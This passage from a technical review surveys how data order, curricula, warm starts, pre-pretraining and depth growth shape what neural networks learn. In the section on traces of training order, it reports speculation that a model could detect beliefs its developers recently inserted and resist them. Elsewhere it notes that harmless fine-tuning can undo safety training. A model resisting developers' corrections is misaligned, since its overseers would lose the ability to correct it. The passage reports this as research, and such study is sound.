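Networks whose data had improved from 80% to 5% gave fewer wrong endings than those on the rising schedule before fine-tuning but more afterwards, so the final result followed the early data rather than the late data. This is strong evidence that early exposure had a lasting effect on behaviour in this small language. The evidence about internal organisation is weaker because the attention tests compared only the rising and constant 40% schedules, which differ in both their early and late data.

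### Simple parts before their combination

An order can also exist inside a single training text, as when a textbook explains two ideas and then combines them. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) studied this with a task that combines two powers:

*y* = *b*^(*a*^*x*) mod 59

With *a* = 2, *b* = 10 and *x* = 3, the inner power is 2³ = 8, and 10⁸ leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 59. Transformers had to infer *a* and *b* from examples. Some trained on sequences with ten examples of *a*^*x*, then ten of *b*^*x*, then four of the combination, *b*^(*a*^*x*). Others saw the same kinds of examples, with only one kind per sequence. The combined task had a third of the total weight in training for both groups.

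With new pairs of *a* and *b*, networks trained on the structured sequences could often solve the combined task before seeing any example of it. They also made fewer errors than the other networks at the same position in a sequence. Lee and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. While the networks worked on the combined task, the probes could easily read the value of *a*^*x* and the identity of *b* from the middle layers of those trained on structured sequences, but this was much harder in the others.

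Probes show that information is present, but not that the network uses it, and the researchers did not intervene on the activations to check. They instead changed the inputs, giving the networks simple examples with one pair of values and combined examples with another. Networks trained on ten, ten and four examples failed completely on this test, which suggests that they were building the answer from its parts.

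Networks trained on four, four and sixteen examples improved slightly despite the mismatch. With so many combined examples, they learned to solve the combined task directly before they learned its parts, and they later used both methods. The arrangement of each sequence thus affected which skill networks learned first and how they solved the task. But the arrangement never changed during a network's training, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of changing the data midway. It also used only two data seeds.

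### Curricula in language-model pretraining

Results from ordinary language models are less encouraging. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens. Every run used the same text samples, either shuffled or sorted by the age at which people usually learn the words, how common the words are, or the variety of verbs.

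To compare the resulting paths, they fitted a hidden Markov model to runs of the smallest Pythia model. A hidden Markov model assumes that a run is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with typical measurements and a fixed probability of moving to each of the others. They used 14 summaries of the weights, such as their overall size, as the measurements and allowed five states.

Models went through the same sequence of phases under every ordering. Sorting by word frequency kept them longer in one phase, and the other two curricula kept them longer in another. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that curricula change which data a model trains on during each phase and how long the phase lasts, but don't create new phases.

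This is evidence that reordering text does not completely change how a model develops. But two networks with similar weight sizes can have different features. For example, two clock networks that use different frequencies probably have similar weight sizes. Fitting the same five states to every run could also hide a phase that occurs under only one curriculum. The result is therefore compatible with Bruijns and colleagues' finding that order changes circuits.

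The curricula did affect performance. In models with up to 160 million weights, shuffled training became less stable late in the run and the loss began to rise, while sorted training largely avoided this. The difference had mostly disappeared at 410 million weights. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one type of grammatical question by about 9 percentage points on average, though not in the 410-million-weight model. Reversing that order removed much of the benefit. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on another type of question by about 14 points. These effects can't be attributed to linguistic difficulty alone, because sorting also changed when models saw each source of text. For instance, the frequency curriculum put more computer code near the beginning.

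Earlier studies also found mixed results. Elgaar and Amiri cite Campos (2021), who found small or negligible effects from linguistic curricula at scale, and Fan and Jaggi (2023), who reported gains from a different ordering. Lee and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2021), who found that curricula bring only marginal benefits on standard benchmarks. These results give little reason to expect a curriculum to improve performance, but they don't show whether it changes a model's internals. In the experiments on easy and hard features, networks reached perfect accuracy in either order but still represented the features differently.

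Competition between tasks is a likely reason for the contrast with the copying experiment. Bruijns and colleagues gave their networks two rules that required different answers to the same string, so mastering one first made a large difference. Sorting natural text by word statistics still leaves most skills mixed together at every point in training.

### Early data that impairs later learning

An early start for one kind of data is a late start for another. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) use the term primacy bias for the harm that early data does to later learning. They measure it as

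Δ = loss after other data first − loss after target data first

where both losses are on the target data, after a long second phase that is the same for both networks.

Their first experiments used small image classifiers. One group began with the real task, and the other began with randomly labeled images. Both then trained mostly on the real task, with random labels in every fourth update. In narrow networks, starting with random labels left a large and lasting gap in accuracy, even though the networks no longer reproduced most of those labels. The gap was much smaller in wider networks and close to zero in the widest. This resembles a critical period, except that the effect nearly disappears when the network has enough spare capacity.

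Harwani and Zheng also compared the units most active on the random-label data after the first phase with those most active on the real task at the end of training. Both the overlap and the bias generally fell as width increased. They suggest that wide networks can learn the new task with different units, whereas narrow ones have to reuse units that early training has specialised. The evidence is correlational, since they did not test this explanation by intervening on the units.

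They then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. Each model spent the first half of training on either English or one other kind of data (code, mathematics, German or Finnish), and the second half on a mix of 75% English and 25% of the other data. At every size, the models that started with English ended with lower English loss. The bias shrank with size in the image classifiers, but these runs do not show whether it also shrinks in language models, because the researchers gave the larger models more data.

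The language-model comparison also has a serious confound, which is the amount of English each model saw. Models that began with English trained on it in 87.5% of their updates, compared with 37.5% for the others, so they would probably have had lower English loss even if order had no effect. Constantinescu and colleagues gave their models equal totals of each language and found that learning English late did no harm. The experiments differ in other ways, but this contrast suggests that quantity explains at least part of the gap Harwani and Zheng found.

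A proposed remedy, Exposure Therapy, replaces a random 30% of updates throughout training with batches from a small, fixed sample of the later English data. It reduced English loss at all three sizes, as well as the combined loss on English and the other data. It also raised the share of English updates from 37.5% to about 56%, so part of the benefit may come from more training on English rather than earlier exposure to it. Separating these effects would require every run to use the same total amount of each kind of data.

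Harwani and Zheng also tested the more usual order, with English first and specialised data second, and Exposure Therapy generally helped there too. When they left English out of the second half, the method made little difference to the loss on code and mathematics, but it still helped with German and Finnish. They did not examine features inside the language models.

### When to introduce safety data

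Developers can also choose when to introduce material about harmful requests. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained language models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They started with text filtered to remove harmful passages, then added safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. The safety data consisted of refusal examples and of harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger. In one version, the researchers also inserted a special tag into harmful text. They trained a final group of models only on filtered text.

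The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers:

| Test | Best time to introduce safety data |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, ordinary generation | After 20% or 60% of training |
| The same, after fine-tuning on mathematics problems | After about 20% |
| Harmful requests, discarding drafts likely to lead to the harm tag | From the start |
| Ease of separating safe from harmful text with a linear probe | From the start, especially with tags |

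Earlier introduction therefore made harmfulness easier to read from the model's activations, but it did not produce the safest behaviour under ordinary generation. A clear internal distinction is useful for monitoring and seems to help the method that discards drafts, but the model may not use it when it answers. The effect of the tags is unsurprising, because representing harmfulness directly helps a model predict a harm tag.

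The part of training that included safety data lasted 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens, so models that started earlier also saw more of it. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make models safer, so timing must matter as well. This doesn't settle the question, because a moderate amount could be better than a small or large one. The researchers sampled answers from each model five times, which measures variation in its answers but not variation between pretraining runs.

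They hypothesize that a delay helps because a model needs stable representations of language before safety training can build on them, and because earlier safety training may teach it superficial rules. They could test this by giving every model the same amount of safety data at different times and comparing the circuits behind the models' refusals, as Bruijns and colleagues did for the copying tasks.

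### Traces of training order in activations

A model's activations can also show roughly when it learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on six sets of facts about historical figures, one set after another. They had replaced the figures' names with random aliases so that the model could not recognise them. They then asked the model new questions about each alias and averaged its activations for each of the six sets.

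The six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training, when projected onto a suitable plane. A linear probe could distinguish aliases the model had learned about in the first stage from those it had learned about in the last with more than 90% accuracy, even for aliases the researchers had not used to train it. When they mixed all six sets from the start, the probe did no better than chance.

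A set's position on the line mostly reflected how recently the model had seen its facts. Training on an earlier set again moved that set to the "most recent" end. Aliases the model had never seen lay at the opposite end, and training on one set for 15 epochs instead of 5 moved it further towards the recent end. The direction may therefore represent something like familiarity. It was similar in separate fine-tuning runs, which suggests that it already existed in the pretrained model. Differences in activation size or the model's confidence did not fully explain the signal.

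The model retained some information about the training order even after further training on shuffled data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained it for another 30 epochs on all six sets shuffled together, and the probe could still distinguish the first set from the last with about 63% accuracy. Recency alone can't explain this, since the model had seen every set equally recently. They suggest that gradient descent did not remove the distinction because it did not interfere with the task. They also trained without weight decay, which might have erased more of it.

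The record of training order was much weaker for individual training questions. When every alias appeared in both training stages but with different questions in each, a probe identified a question's stage with only about 60% accuracy, and mixed training removed this signal completely.

After further fine-tuning, the model could itself identify which of two training stages an alias came from, with about 80% accuracy on aliases left out of that fine-tuning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues speculate that a model might use this information to recognise beliefs that developers recently inserted, and perhaps to resist them. They have not shown that models use it without being trained to do so.

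## Starting from already trained weights

When developers fine-tune a model or update it with new data, training starts from weights already trained on earlier data. This warm start usually saves computation because the network does not have to relearn everything. But networks sometimes learn a task less well from trained weights than from random ones.

### When earlier training hurts

*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2020) reports on image classifiers trained on part of a dataset and then on all of it. These networks fitted the full dataset sooner than freshly initialised ones but classified new images less accurately. Both finished training on the same data, so the difference in accuracy came from the earlier training on part of it.

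A single-layer network whose loss is convex with one minimum would not show this effect if it trained to convergence, as in the curriculum theory of Saglietti and colleagues. A deep network also learns the features that its output layer uses, and early training can have a lasting influence on those features.

*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to four image datasets, each with a different architecture. The networks first trained on between 10% and 100% of the images, with up to half of the labels replaced by random ones, and then on all the images with correct labels. Smaller first-phase datasets and noisier labels each lowered the final test accuracy, and combining them lowered it further, although the networks fitted the final training data almost perfectly. All the networks made the same number of updates in the first phase, so longer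 training can't explain why small datasets did more damage. The optimiser was reset between phases, so only the weights could carry the damage into the second phase.

### Loss of plasticity

Plasticity is a network's remaining ability to learn from new data, which includes both fitting the data and generalising from them. The networks that Lee and colleagues trained could still fit new data but generalised less well. Networks that learn a long series of tasks can also lose the ability to fit new data. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits with random labels, drawing new labels for every task. After 50 tasks, its training accuracy had fallen from 100% to the level of guessing.

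Researchers have proposed several causes. Units can stop responding, and the optimiser's running averages can still reflect the previous task. The loss can also lose curvature in many directions, which restricts the directions available for later updates. Another suspect is the growth of the weights, which makes each update less effective. In a network with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by a constant may leave the output unchanged, so only the size of an update relative to the weights matters. This gives an effective learning rate of

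η / ‖*w*‖² for gradient descent, and η / ‖*w*‖ for Adam

If the weights double in size while the nominal rate η stays the same, the effective rate falls to a quarter under gradient descent and to half under Adam.

These explanations account better for failures to fit new training data than for poor generalisation. Lee and colleagues found that neither the size of the weights, the share of active units, nor the number of independent directions in the features consistently tracked test accuracy. They also tried four methods designed to keep networks trainable, and all four sped up fitting of the training data but none improved test accuracy. Weight decay and random alterations to the images helped more.

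The best single remedy in most of these tests was shrink-and-perturb, which Ash and Adams had proposed. It scales down the trained weights and adds random noise:

*w*_new = α*w* + noise, with α between 0 and 1

Lee and colleagues used a version without noise, in which each new weight was 80% its original random value and 20% its trained value. Combining it with weight decay and altered images brought the networks close to the accuracy of networks trained from scratch. But because this method discards most of the earlier solution, we can't tell which part was harmful, and the method may also remove something useful.

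### Raising the learning rate again

In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) propose that grokking and harmful warm starts are versions of the same problem. In both, a network fits its training data with features that generalise poorly and then has to replace them. The poor features come from random starting weights in grokking and from training on earlier data in a warm start. If the same process replaces both, a method that speeds up grokking should also undo the harm from a warm start.

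The method rescales each layer's weights to their original size during training, which stops the effective learning rate from falling as the weights grow, and then raises the learning rate for a while. The first test was addition modulo 117, with 20% of all pairs as training data. Raising the rate to 0.01 made networks generalise even after several hundred thousand steps without progress, but raising it to 0.001 did not. This may also explain why weight decay speeds up grokking, since smaller weights mean a higher effective learning rate.

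Changing the features quickly was not always enough, since a network can evidently replace one set of poor features with another. After normalisation layers were added, networks with rescaled weights no longer generalised at any learning rate tested. The new layers had made the inputs to attention too large, and the networks recovered only when weight decay also acted on the layers' scaling factors.

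To test warm starts, Lyle and colleagues trained image classifiers on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the whole dataset for another 70. When they rescaled the weights and raised the learning rate again, all three groups reached the same final accuracy. Without rescaling, a gap in accuracy remained, and updates of similar size changed the features less in the second phase, both in how the network related images to one another and in which units responded to each image.

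This is good evidence that the effective learning rate controls how easily a network can overwrite its earlier features. It is consistent with the two-weight network, in which large steps erased the record of the starting point. But the researchers measured how much the features changed, not what they represented. The method is also harder to use in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from the results of its own actions. Repeatedly raising the rate helped in some Atari games and made training unstable in others. Stopping the increases partway through training gave more reliable gains.

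### Changing the task gradually

Liu and Mou reduced the loss of plasticity by changing the data instead of the optimiser. They moved gradually from one task to the next, whereas most studies of the problem switch abruptly. In their digit experiment, they first blended the old labels into a uniform distribution over the ten classes, then into the new labels. A quarter of the way through the change, the target probabilities were 55% for the old label and 5% for each of the others. For text tasks, they replaced old examples with new ones a few at a time.

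Networks kept learning better when the steps between tasks were smaller. With abrupt changes, performance dropped sharply after about 20 tasks on digits and 12 on a letter cipher. When each change was spread over 50 small steps, performance stayed high throughout. Liu and Mou explain this with a theorem showing that gradient descent can follow a minimum from one task to the next if the minimum lies in a bowl-shaped basin and each step moves the basin only slightly. The theorem assumes that every change slightly stretches or rotates the loss surface, which real task changes may not do.

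Blending labels may also work for the simpler reason that the network has to unlearn its old answers before it learns new ones. Halfway through each change, the correct response to every image is to give all ten labels the same probability. This can't explain the results for text, where the researchers mixed complete examples from the two tasks.

### Abstract data before language

Some warm starts are useful even when the early data look nothing like the later data. In pre-pretraining, developers train a language model briefly on artificial sequences before they train it on ordinary text. (Researchers also call it procedural pretraining when a simple algorithm generates the sequences.)

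Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained models on a formal language called Shuffle-Dyck before training them on natural language. Its strings are made of brackets. Every bracket must eventually close, but brackets of different types may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". According to Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, the bracket training let a model with a billion weights reach its usual loss with a third fewer tokens. Hu and colleagues also pruned the trained models and found that they still used attention heads formed on the brackets to process language.

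In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of tasks, such as sorting a sequence, removing repeated symbols and merging two lists. With about two million tokens of such data, or 0.3% of the total, a small model reached its usual loss on web text using 55% of the usual amount of that text. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, the extra training phase lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 28.8 to 27.3.

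To find out which parts of the network carried the benefit, Jiang and colleagues examined two-layer transformers with eight attention heads. They measured how widely each head spreads its attention by its entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of attention that goes to token *i*. A head that divides its attention equally among *n* tokens has an entropy of log *n*. After pretraining on one artificial task and fine-tuning on another, five heads had an entropy of about 0.8, which is equivalent to dividing attention equally between about two tokens. The other three had an entropy of about 3.0, which is equivalent to dividing it equally among about twenty.

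The researchers then copied only the three most sharply focused heads into a fresh network. This helped as much as copying all the attention layers, and sometimes more, while copying the three least focused heads barely helped. Sharp focus alone did not explain the benefit, because forcing three heads of a fresh network to be equally focused helped much less. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer also removed most of the advantage, so the benefit depended on how the weights were arranged and not just on their size.

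This experiment used tiny networks and artificial tasks, and it provides no direct evidence about language. The researchers also chose the heads after fine-tuning had finished, so their choice used information from the end of training, as the choice of a lottery ticket's mask does.

### An inherited induction circuit

Fittschen and colleagues ran a more direct test with language models of 127 million weights. They trained "donor" models on English, German or Turkish text, on Shuffle-Dyck, or on English with every word replaced by its part of speech. They then discarded each donor's vocabulary, embeddings and output layer, kept the rest, and trained the result on new English text.

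After training on 10 million words, the best English donor lowered perplexity by 45% compared with a random start, which is a drop of about 0.6 in loss. German and Turkish donors lowered perplexity by 35% and 37%, so most of the benefit did not require a donor trained on English. Part-of-speech donors lowered it by 20% and Shuffle-Dyck donors by 11%.

The researchers traced most of the English donor's benefit to induction heads and the components that supply them, which together continue repeated patterns. They copied different parts of the donor into a random network, and in a second test gave those parts of the donor new random weights. The percentages compare the resulting gain after 30 million words with that of the complete donor:

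| Part of the English donor | Gain when copied into a random network | Gain left after randomising it in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| Six heads of the induction circuit | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and those six heads | 79% | 6% |

The heads needed the first layer partly because its feed-forward part supplied a constant signal. A head that always attends to the previous token must do so whatever the tokens are, so it needs an input that is the same at every position. Removing the feed-forward part's output cut one such head's attention to the previous token from 99% to 3%, but replacing the varying output with its average left the head working normally.

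They then built the circuit by hand in a randomly initialized network, using the donor's head positions and statistics measured from its circuit, but none of its weights. This network reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the donor and 88.4 for a random start. The head start therefore came from what the circuit does, not from other information about language stored in the donor's weights.

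The advantage shrank as randomly initialised models formed their own induction heads, between about 15 and 30 million words into training. After 300 million words, the English donor's lead was about 1%, within the variation between seeds. One Shuffle-Dyck donor still led by 3%, although it had contained no induction heads. Fittschen and colleagues do not know what produced this smaller but more durable benefit.

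The warm start also determined where the circuit formed. When the researchers trained the same random network three times, with different embeddings, data orders and tokenizers, 12 different heads became induction heads, and no two runs had any in common. When they started from the English donor, only four heads became induction heads across all the runs, three of them in every run. A researcher could therefore know where to look for this circuit before language training began, a benefit that loss does not measure.

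### Why the gains vary

Other researchers have found the benefits of pre-pretraining less reliable. Fittschen and colleagues describe a replication by Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, in which the gains from formal languages were not consistent across model sizes, tokenizers and languages. They also cite *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026), which found that spending the same computation on ordinary text worked at least as well. Adding the artificial data to the usual training helped only with small amounts of text, and the gain depended on how the comparison model was initialised.

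A circuit that every model soon learns would produce this pattern, because inheriting it helps only until the other models learn it too. The length of training therefore matters when comparing studies. Jiang and colleagues trained their largest web-text model on only about five tokens per weight, so it is unclear whether its advantage would have lasted with more training.

There may also be a more durable benefit that loss does not reflect. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to read instructions that add items to a stack or remove the most recent one, and then list what remains. After "add A, add B, remove, add C", the stack contains A and C. This task took up about 1% of training, and the rest was ordinary educational text.

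At 135 million weights, these models predicted text about as well as models without the warm-up. But after fine-tuning, they scored up to 3.9 points higher (out of 100) on questions that require several facts. The gains were mostly on questions where one answer leads to the next, such as finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas. There was no consistent gain on questions that compare separate facts. The advantage appeared at every checkpoint tested, through 2.7 billion tokens of text.

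Shinnick and colleagues also varied when they inserted the stack task: at the start of language training, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or at the end. The gain was largest at the start, smaller at the intermediate points, and absent on average at the end. This is good evidence that early exposure does something later exposure cannot, at least in small models. The researchers did not look for the circuit responsible, so it is unclear whether the stack task leaves a lasting mechanism or makes a different one easier to learn from text.

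### Number features in pretrained embeddings

Embeddings, which Fittschen and colleagues discarded, can also carry over useful structure from earlier training. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that pretrained models represent numbers partly as waves, much as networks trained on clock arithmetic do. When adding, the models' feed-forward layers mainly used slow waves to estimate the size of the sum, while attention layers mainly used fast ones to determine details such as whether it was odd or even.

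Models trained on addition from scratch used only the slow waves and were less accurate. Giving a randomly initialised model the pretrained embeddings restored the lost accuracy. This resembles Xu and colleagues' result from transferring a small network's embedding, except that here the useful features came from ordinary text.

### What fine-tuning does to existing circuits

Fine-tuning could build new circuits, strengthen old ones or add a thin layer of control over them. Researchers have found evidence for each, and differences between their tasks probably explain much of the disagreement.

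*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examined how Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which box. Versions fine-tuned on other material, including arithmetic, did this better than the original. The fine-tuned versions used mostly the same circuit as the original, and improved mainly because they handled information about position better.

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) used small models whose abilities the researchers could control. Fine-tuning typically added what they call a wrapper, a minimal change that altered how the model used an ability without removing it. Abilities that seemed to have disappeared came back after a little more training. This would help explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's safety training.

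Both studies concern abilities the model already had. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead examines mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning produced large gains. The circuits before and after fine-tuning contained mostly the same components, but the connections between them changed considerably, so comparing only the components could miss the change. Taken with the two earlier studies, this result suggests that how much fine-tuning rewires a model depends on how much of the task the model could already do.

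### Early tasks and the direction of later change

Earlier training may also influence which changes a network makes next. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning*, tested this with four pretrained image models that learned a series of classification tasks while rehearsing examples from earlier ones. After each task, the researchers recorded the models' features for a fixed set of images. The change between two tasks is

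*D* = *Z*_after − *Z*_before

where each *Z* has one row per image, and the researchers subtract any shift that all the images share. They took the main directions of change during the second task and called the space they span a scaffold. It had between 8 and 24 dimensions, out of 192 to 1,024. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the scaffold, its share of a later change is

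coverage = ‖*DU*‖² / ‖*D*‖²

To isolate the effect of an earlier task, one experiment used two copies of a network that had already learned a first task. One copy then learned to recognise trucks and ships, while the other learned to recognise horses and airplanes. Finally, both learned to recognise birds and automobiles from identical batches, with a fresh optimiser and no further examples from their second tasks.

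In ResNet-18, the first copy's own scaffold covered 26.9% of its later change, while the other copy's scaffold covered 22.9%. For the second copy, the figures were 26.4% and 20.9%. On average, a copy's own scaffold covered more of its later change in all four models and on both datasets, with a largest difference of about 16 percentage points. The difference usually shrank during another shared task but did not disappear.

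Deng and colleagues also penalised changes within a scaffold to test whether networks needed them. This slowed learning of a new task more than penalising the same number of random directions, though the difference was statistically clear in only five of eight comparisons. When they matched the constraints by how much change each one removed, restricting the scaffold lowered average accuracy during learning by 6 to 22 points more than restricting random directions did, and all eight differences were statistically clear.

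Because the later training was identical, this is strong evidence that a recent task affects how a network adapts. It is weaker evidence about early training in general, because the models were already trained on large image collections before their first task. Without rehearsal the results were mixed, and in one model the scaffold eventually covered less of the change than random directions did. The study does not identify what the scaffold's directions represent.

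### What makes an inheritance useful

A trained network's attention layers can help it learn a new task while its other layers interfere. Jiang and colleagues trained small transformers to copy sequences and then to find one value in a list of 30 labelled values. Networks that started the second task with random weights reached 11% accuracy, and those that kept all their weights from copying reached 19%. Keeping only the attention layers and randomising the rest raised accuracy to 99%.

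Whether a component helps also depends on the next task. Attention layers trained to remove repeated symbols raised accuracy on the list task from 11% to 89%, but lowered average accuracy on one form of addition from 76% to 54%, though the addition results varied widely between seeds. Surface similarity between tasks doesn't reliably predict what will transfer. Shinnick and colleagues replaced the stack with a queue, in which "remove" deletes the oldest item instead of the newest. Models trained on the queue read the same instructions as those trained on the stack, but later answered questions worse than models with no warm-up.

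The amount of early training matters too. In Fittschen and colleagues' experiments, donors trained on only a million words made later models worse at every budget above a million words. After training on 10 to 30 million words of English, the later models had perplexity 24% to 51% higher than models that started from random weights. The researchers have no explanation. Such a donor may have adapted to a small sample without forming a complete circuit, which would make it like the classifiers that began with a tenth of their images.

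An inherited structure does lasting harm only if later training fails to replace it. Raising the effective learning rate makes replacement easier, but it might also destroy a useful circuit. One could test this by applying Lyle and colleagues' method to a model with inherited induction heads and checking whether the heads survive. Keeping selected components and randomising the rest avoids the problem if researchers know in advance which components to keep. They can identify induction heads with a simple test on repeated random tokens, but nobody yet knows what to look for in the stack task.

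## Growing the network or switching the objective partway

Developers can also copy trained layers within a single training run. In depth growth, they start with a few layers and insert copies of them as training continues. The finished network has the same architecture as one trained at full depth from the beginning, so comparing the two shows what difference growing the network made. Developers can instead keep the architecture fixed and change the objective partway through, for example from predicting the next word to filling in blanks.

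### How depth growth works

A typical run goes like this:

1. Train a network with four layers.
2. Copy four consecutive layers, along with the optimiser's running averages for their weights.
3. Insert the copy directly after the original.
4. Train all the layers together. The copy starts out identical to the original, but the two can then change separately.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network reaches its full depth.

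Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, set the length of each stage with a simple rule. If a run has *K* stages and *T* steps in total, stage *i* lasts

*T*ᵢ = *T* *i*^α / (1^α + 2^α + … + *K*^α)

A larger α gives deeper stages a larger share of the training steps. *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) used α = 1 and *T* = 50,000 to grow an image model to 24 layers, so the six stages took 1/21, 2/21 and so on up to 6/21 of the steps.

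They compared three ways of choosing which layers to copy. Stacking copies the last four layers. MIDAS, which Saunshi and colleagues introduced, divides the network into blocks of four layers and copies the middle block, or the earlier of the two middle blocks if the number of blocks is even. LIDAS copies the four layers at the exact centre, even if they span two blocks.

| Step | Depth | Stacking copies layers | MIDAS copies layers | LIDAS copies layers |
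|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,380 | 4 → 8 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| 7,141 | 8 → 12 | 5–8 | 1–4 | 3–6 |
| 14,283 | 12 → 16 | 9–12 | 5–8 | 5–8 |
| 23,806 | 16 → 20 | 13–16 | 5–8 | 7–10 |
| 35,710 | 20 → 24 | 17–20 | 9–12 | 9–12 |

Over these 50,000 steps the model has 17.3 layers on average instead of 24, which is why growth saves computation.

All three methods also produce a pattern that repeats every four layers. If the original layers are A, B, C and D, the order after the first insertion is ABCD ABCD. LIDAS then copies the middle four, CDAB, and inserts the copy right after them, which gives ABCD ABCD ABCD. The same thing happens at every later step, so layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 of the finished network all descend from layer A. The pattern is therefore present as soon as the copies are inserted, but it is an open question whether it lasts once they can change separately.

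Saunshi and colleagues copied layers from the middle because the last layers of a transformer do a different job from the others, and stacking leaves former last layers in the middle of the network. They compared the methods on language models with 1.5 billion weights that saw the same text in the same order. With α = 2, ordinary training reached a loss of 1.996, MIDAS 2.009 and stacking 2.024. MIDAS nevertheless scored 29.0% on maths word problems, compared with 23.5% for ordinary training and 17.3% for stacking. It did slightly worse on questions that test memorised facts. In models with 8 billion weights, ordinary training and MIDAS reached almost equal losses (1.841 and 1.844), but MIDAS scored 43.1% on the maths problems, compared with 34.9% for ordinary training.

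### The disturbance after an insertion

Inserting a copied block changes the network's output, because activations now pass through the same computation twice. Some growth methods try to avoid this by keeping the loss unchanged. In *Landscape-Aware Growing*, Karp, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small initial change in loss leads to a better model. They took a 12-layer BERT model trained for 500,000 steps and added four layers in 30 ways, varying where the layers went, how they were interleaved with the old ones, and whether they were copied or randomly initialized. They then trained each enlarged model for another 100,000 steps on the same data in the same order.

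The loss immediately after the insertion had a correlation of −0.51 with the final loss, so methods that disturbed the model less tended to end up worse. After 5,000 further steps, the correlation was 0.98. The best method was already ahead after about 50 steps and had the lowest loss at step 200.

Karp and colleagues suggest that the network first adapts quickly to its new layers and then improves at a slower, more predictable rate. If so, the period just after an insertion resembles the start of training, when small differences can have lasting effects. But they measured only loss, so their results don't show whether the network's features settle as quickly.

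### What growth changes inside a language model

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) introduced LIDAS and examined how growth affects a model's internals. The "curse of depth" is the tendency of later layers in ordinary transformers to contribute little to the output. The researchers trained 24-layer models with 1.7 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. They also tested LayerNorm-Scaling for comparison, a method that rescales the inputs of late layers to make those layers more useful.

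| | Ordinary | LayerNorm-Scaling | MIDAS | LIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.96 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| Maths word problems | 13.8% | 11.0% | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| Reasoning primitives | 34.8% | 44.4% | 40.9% | 47.3% |
| Maths word problems, after further training on maths text | 23.3% | 17.8% | 24.0% | 24.6% |

Reasoning primitives are short artificial tasks, such as reading "a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b" and giving the value of c. The grown models did better on these and on the maths problems with about 22% less computation. Further training on maths text reduced LIDAS's lead on the word problems from almost five points to just over one, so part of the advantage may come from how readily a model uses what it has learned. The researchers ran a second seed only for models with 360 million weights, where the differences were smaller, so we don't know how much the larger model's scores would vary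 between runs.

Several tests looked for differences inside the models. The first measures how far through the network the important computation happens. The researchers removed one layer's contribution from the earlier part of a text and measured how much the model's predictions for the later part changed. If *d*_ℓ is the change caused by removing layer ℓ, then

depth score = Σ ℓ *d*_ℓ / Σ *d*_ℓ

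The score is the average position of the layers, weighted by their influence on later tokens. Both grown models scored higher than the ordinary one, especially on maths text.

In another test, the researchers read out an answer at each layer, before the model had finished. They trained a small linear adapter for each layer to convert its activations into a form the output stage can use. On one of the variable tasks, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. The five most likely next tokens also kept changing until later layers in the grown models than in the ordinary one.

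Greater use of late layers doesn't fully explain the better scores. The model trained with LayerNorm-Scaling had a lower depth score than the ordinary model, yet it beat both the ordinary model and MIDAS on the reasoning primitives.

The researchers then rearranged the layers of the finished models. Swapping two neighbouring groups of four layers in the middle damaged the grown models much less than the ordinary one. When they swapped two groups of eight, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to chance, while the grown models stayed above it. Each group in a grown model therefore seems to work partly as a unit that can function at more than one depth.

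The order of layers within a group matters. Reversing four consecutive layers hurt the grown models far more than swapping whole groups, and the damage was greatest when the four layers spanned two groups. The layers in a group also had different roles. Attention contributed least in the first layer and most in the fourth. Skipping the second layer strongly disrupted the third, which drew directly on the output of almost every earlier layer. Kapl and colleagues suggest that the second layer prepares information and the third gathers it, but they did not identify that information.

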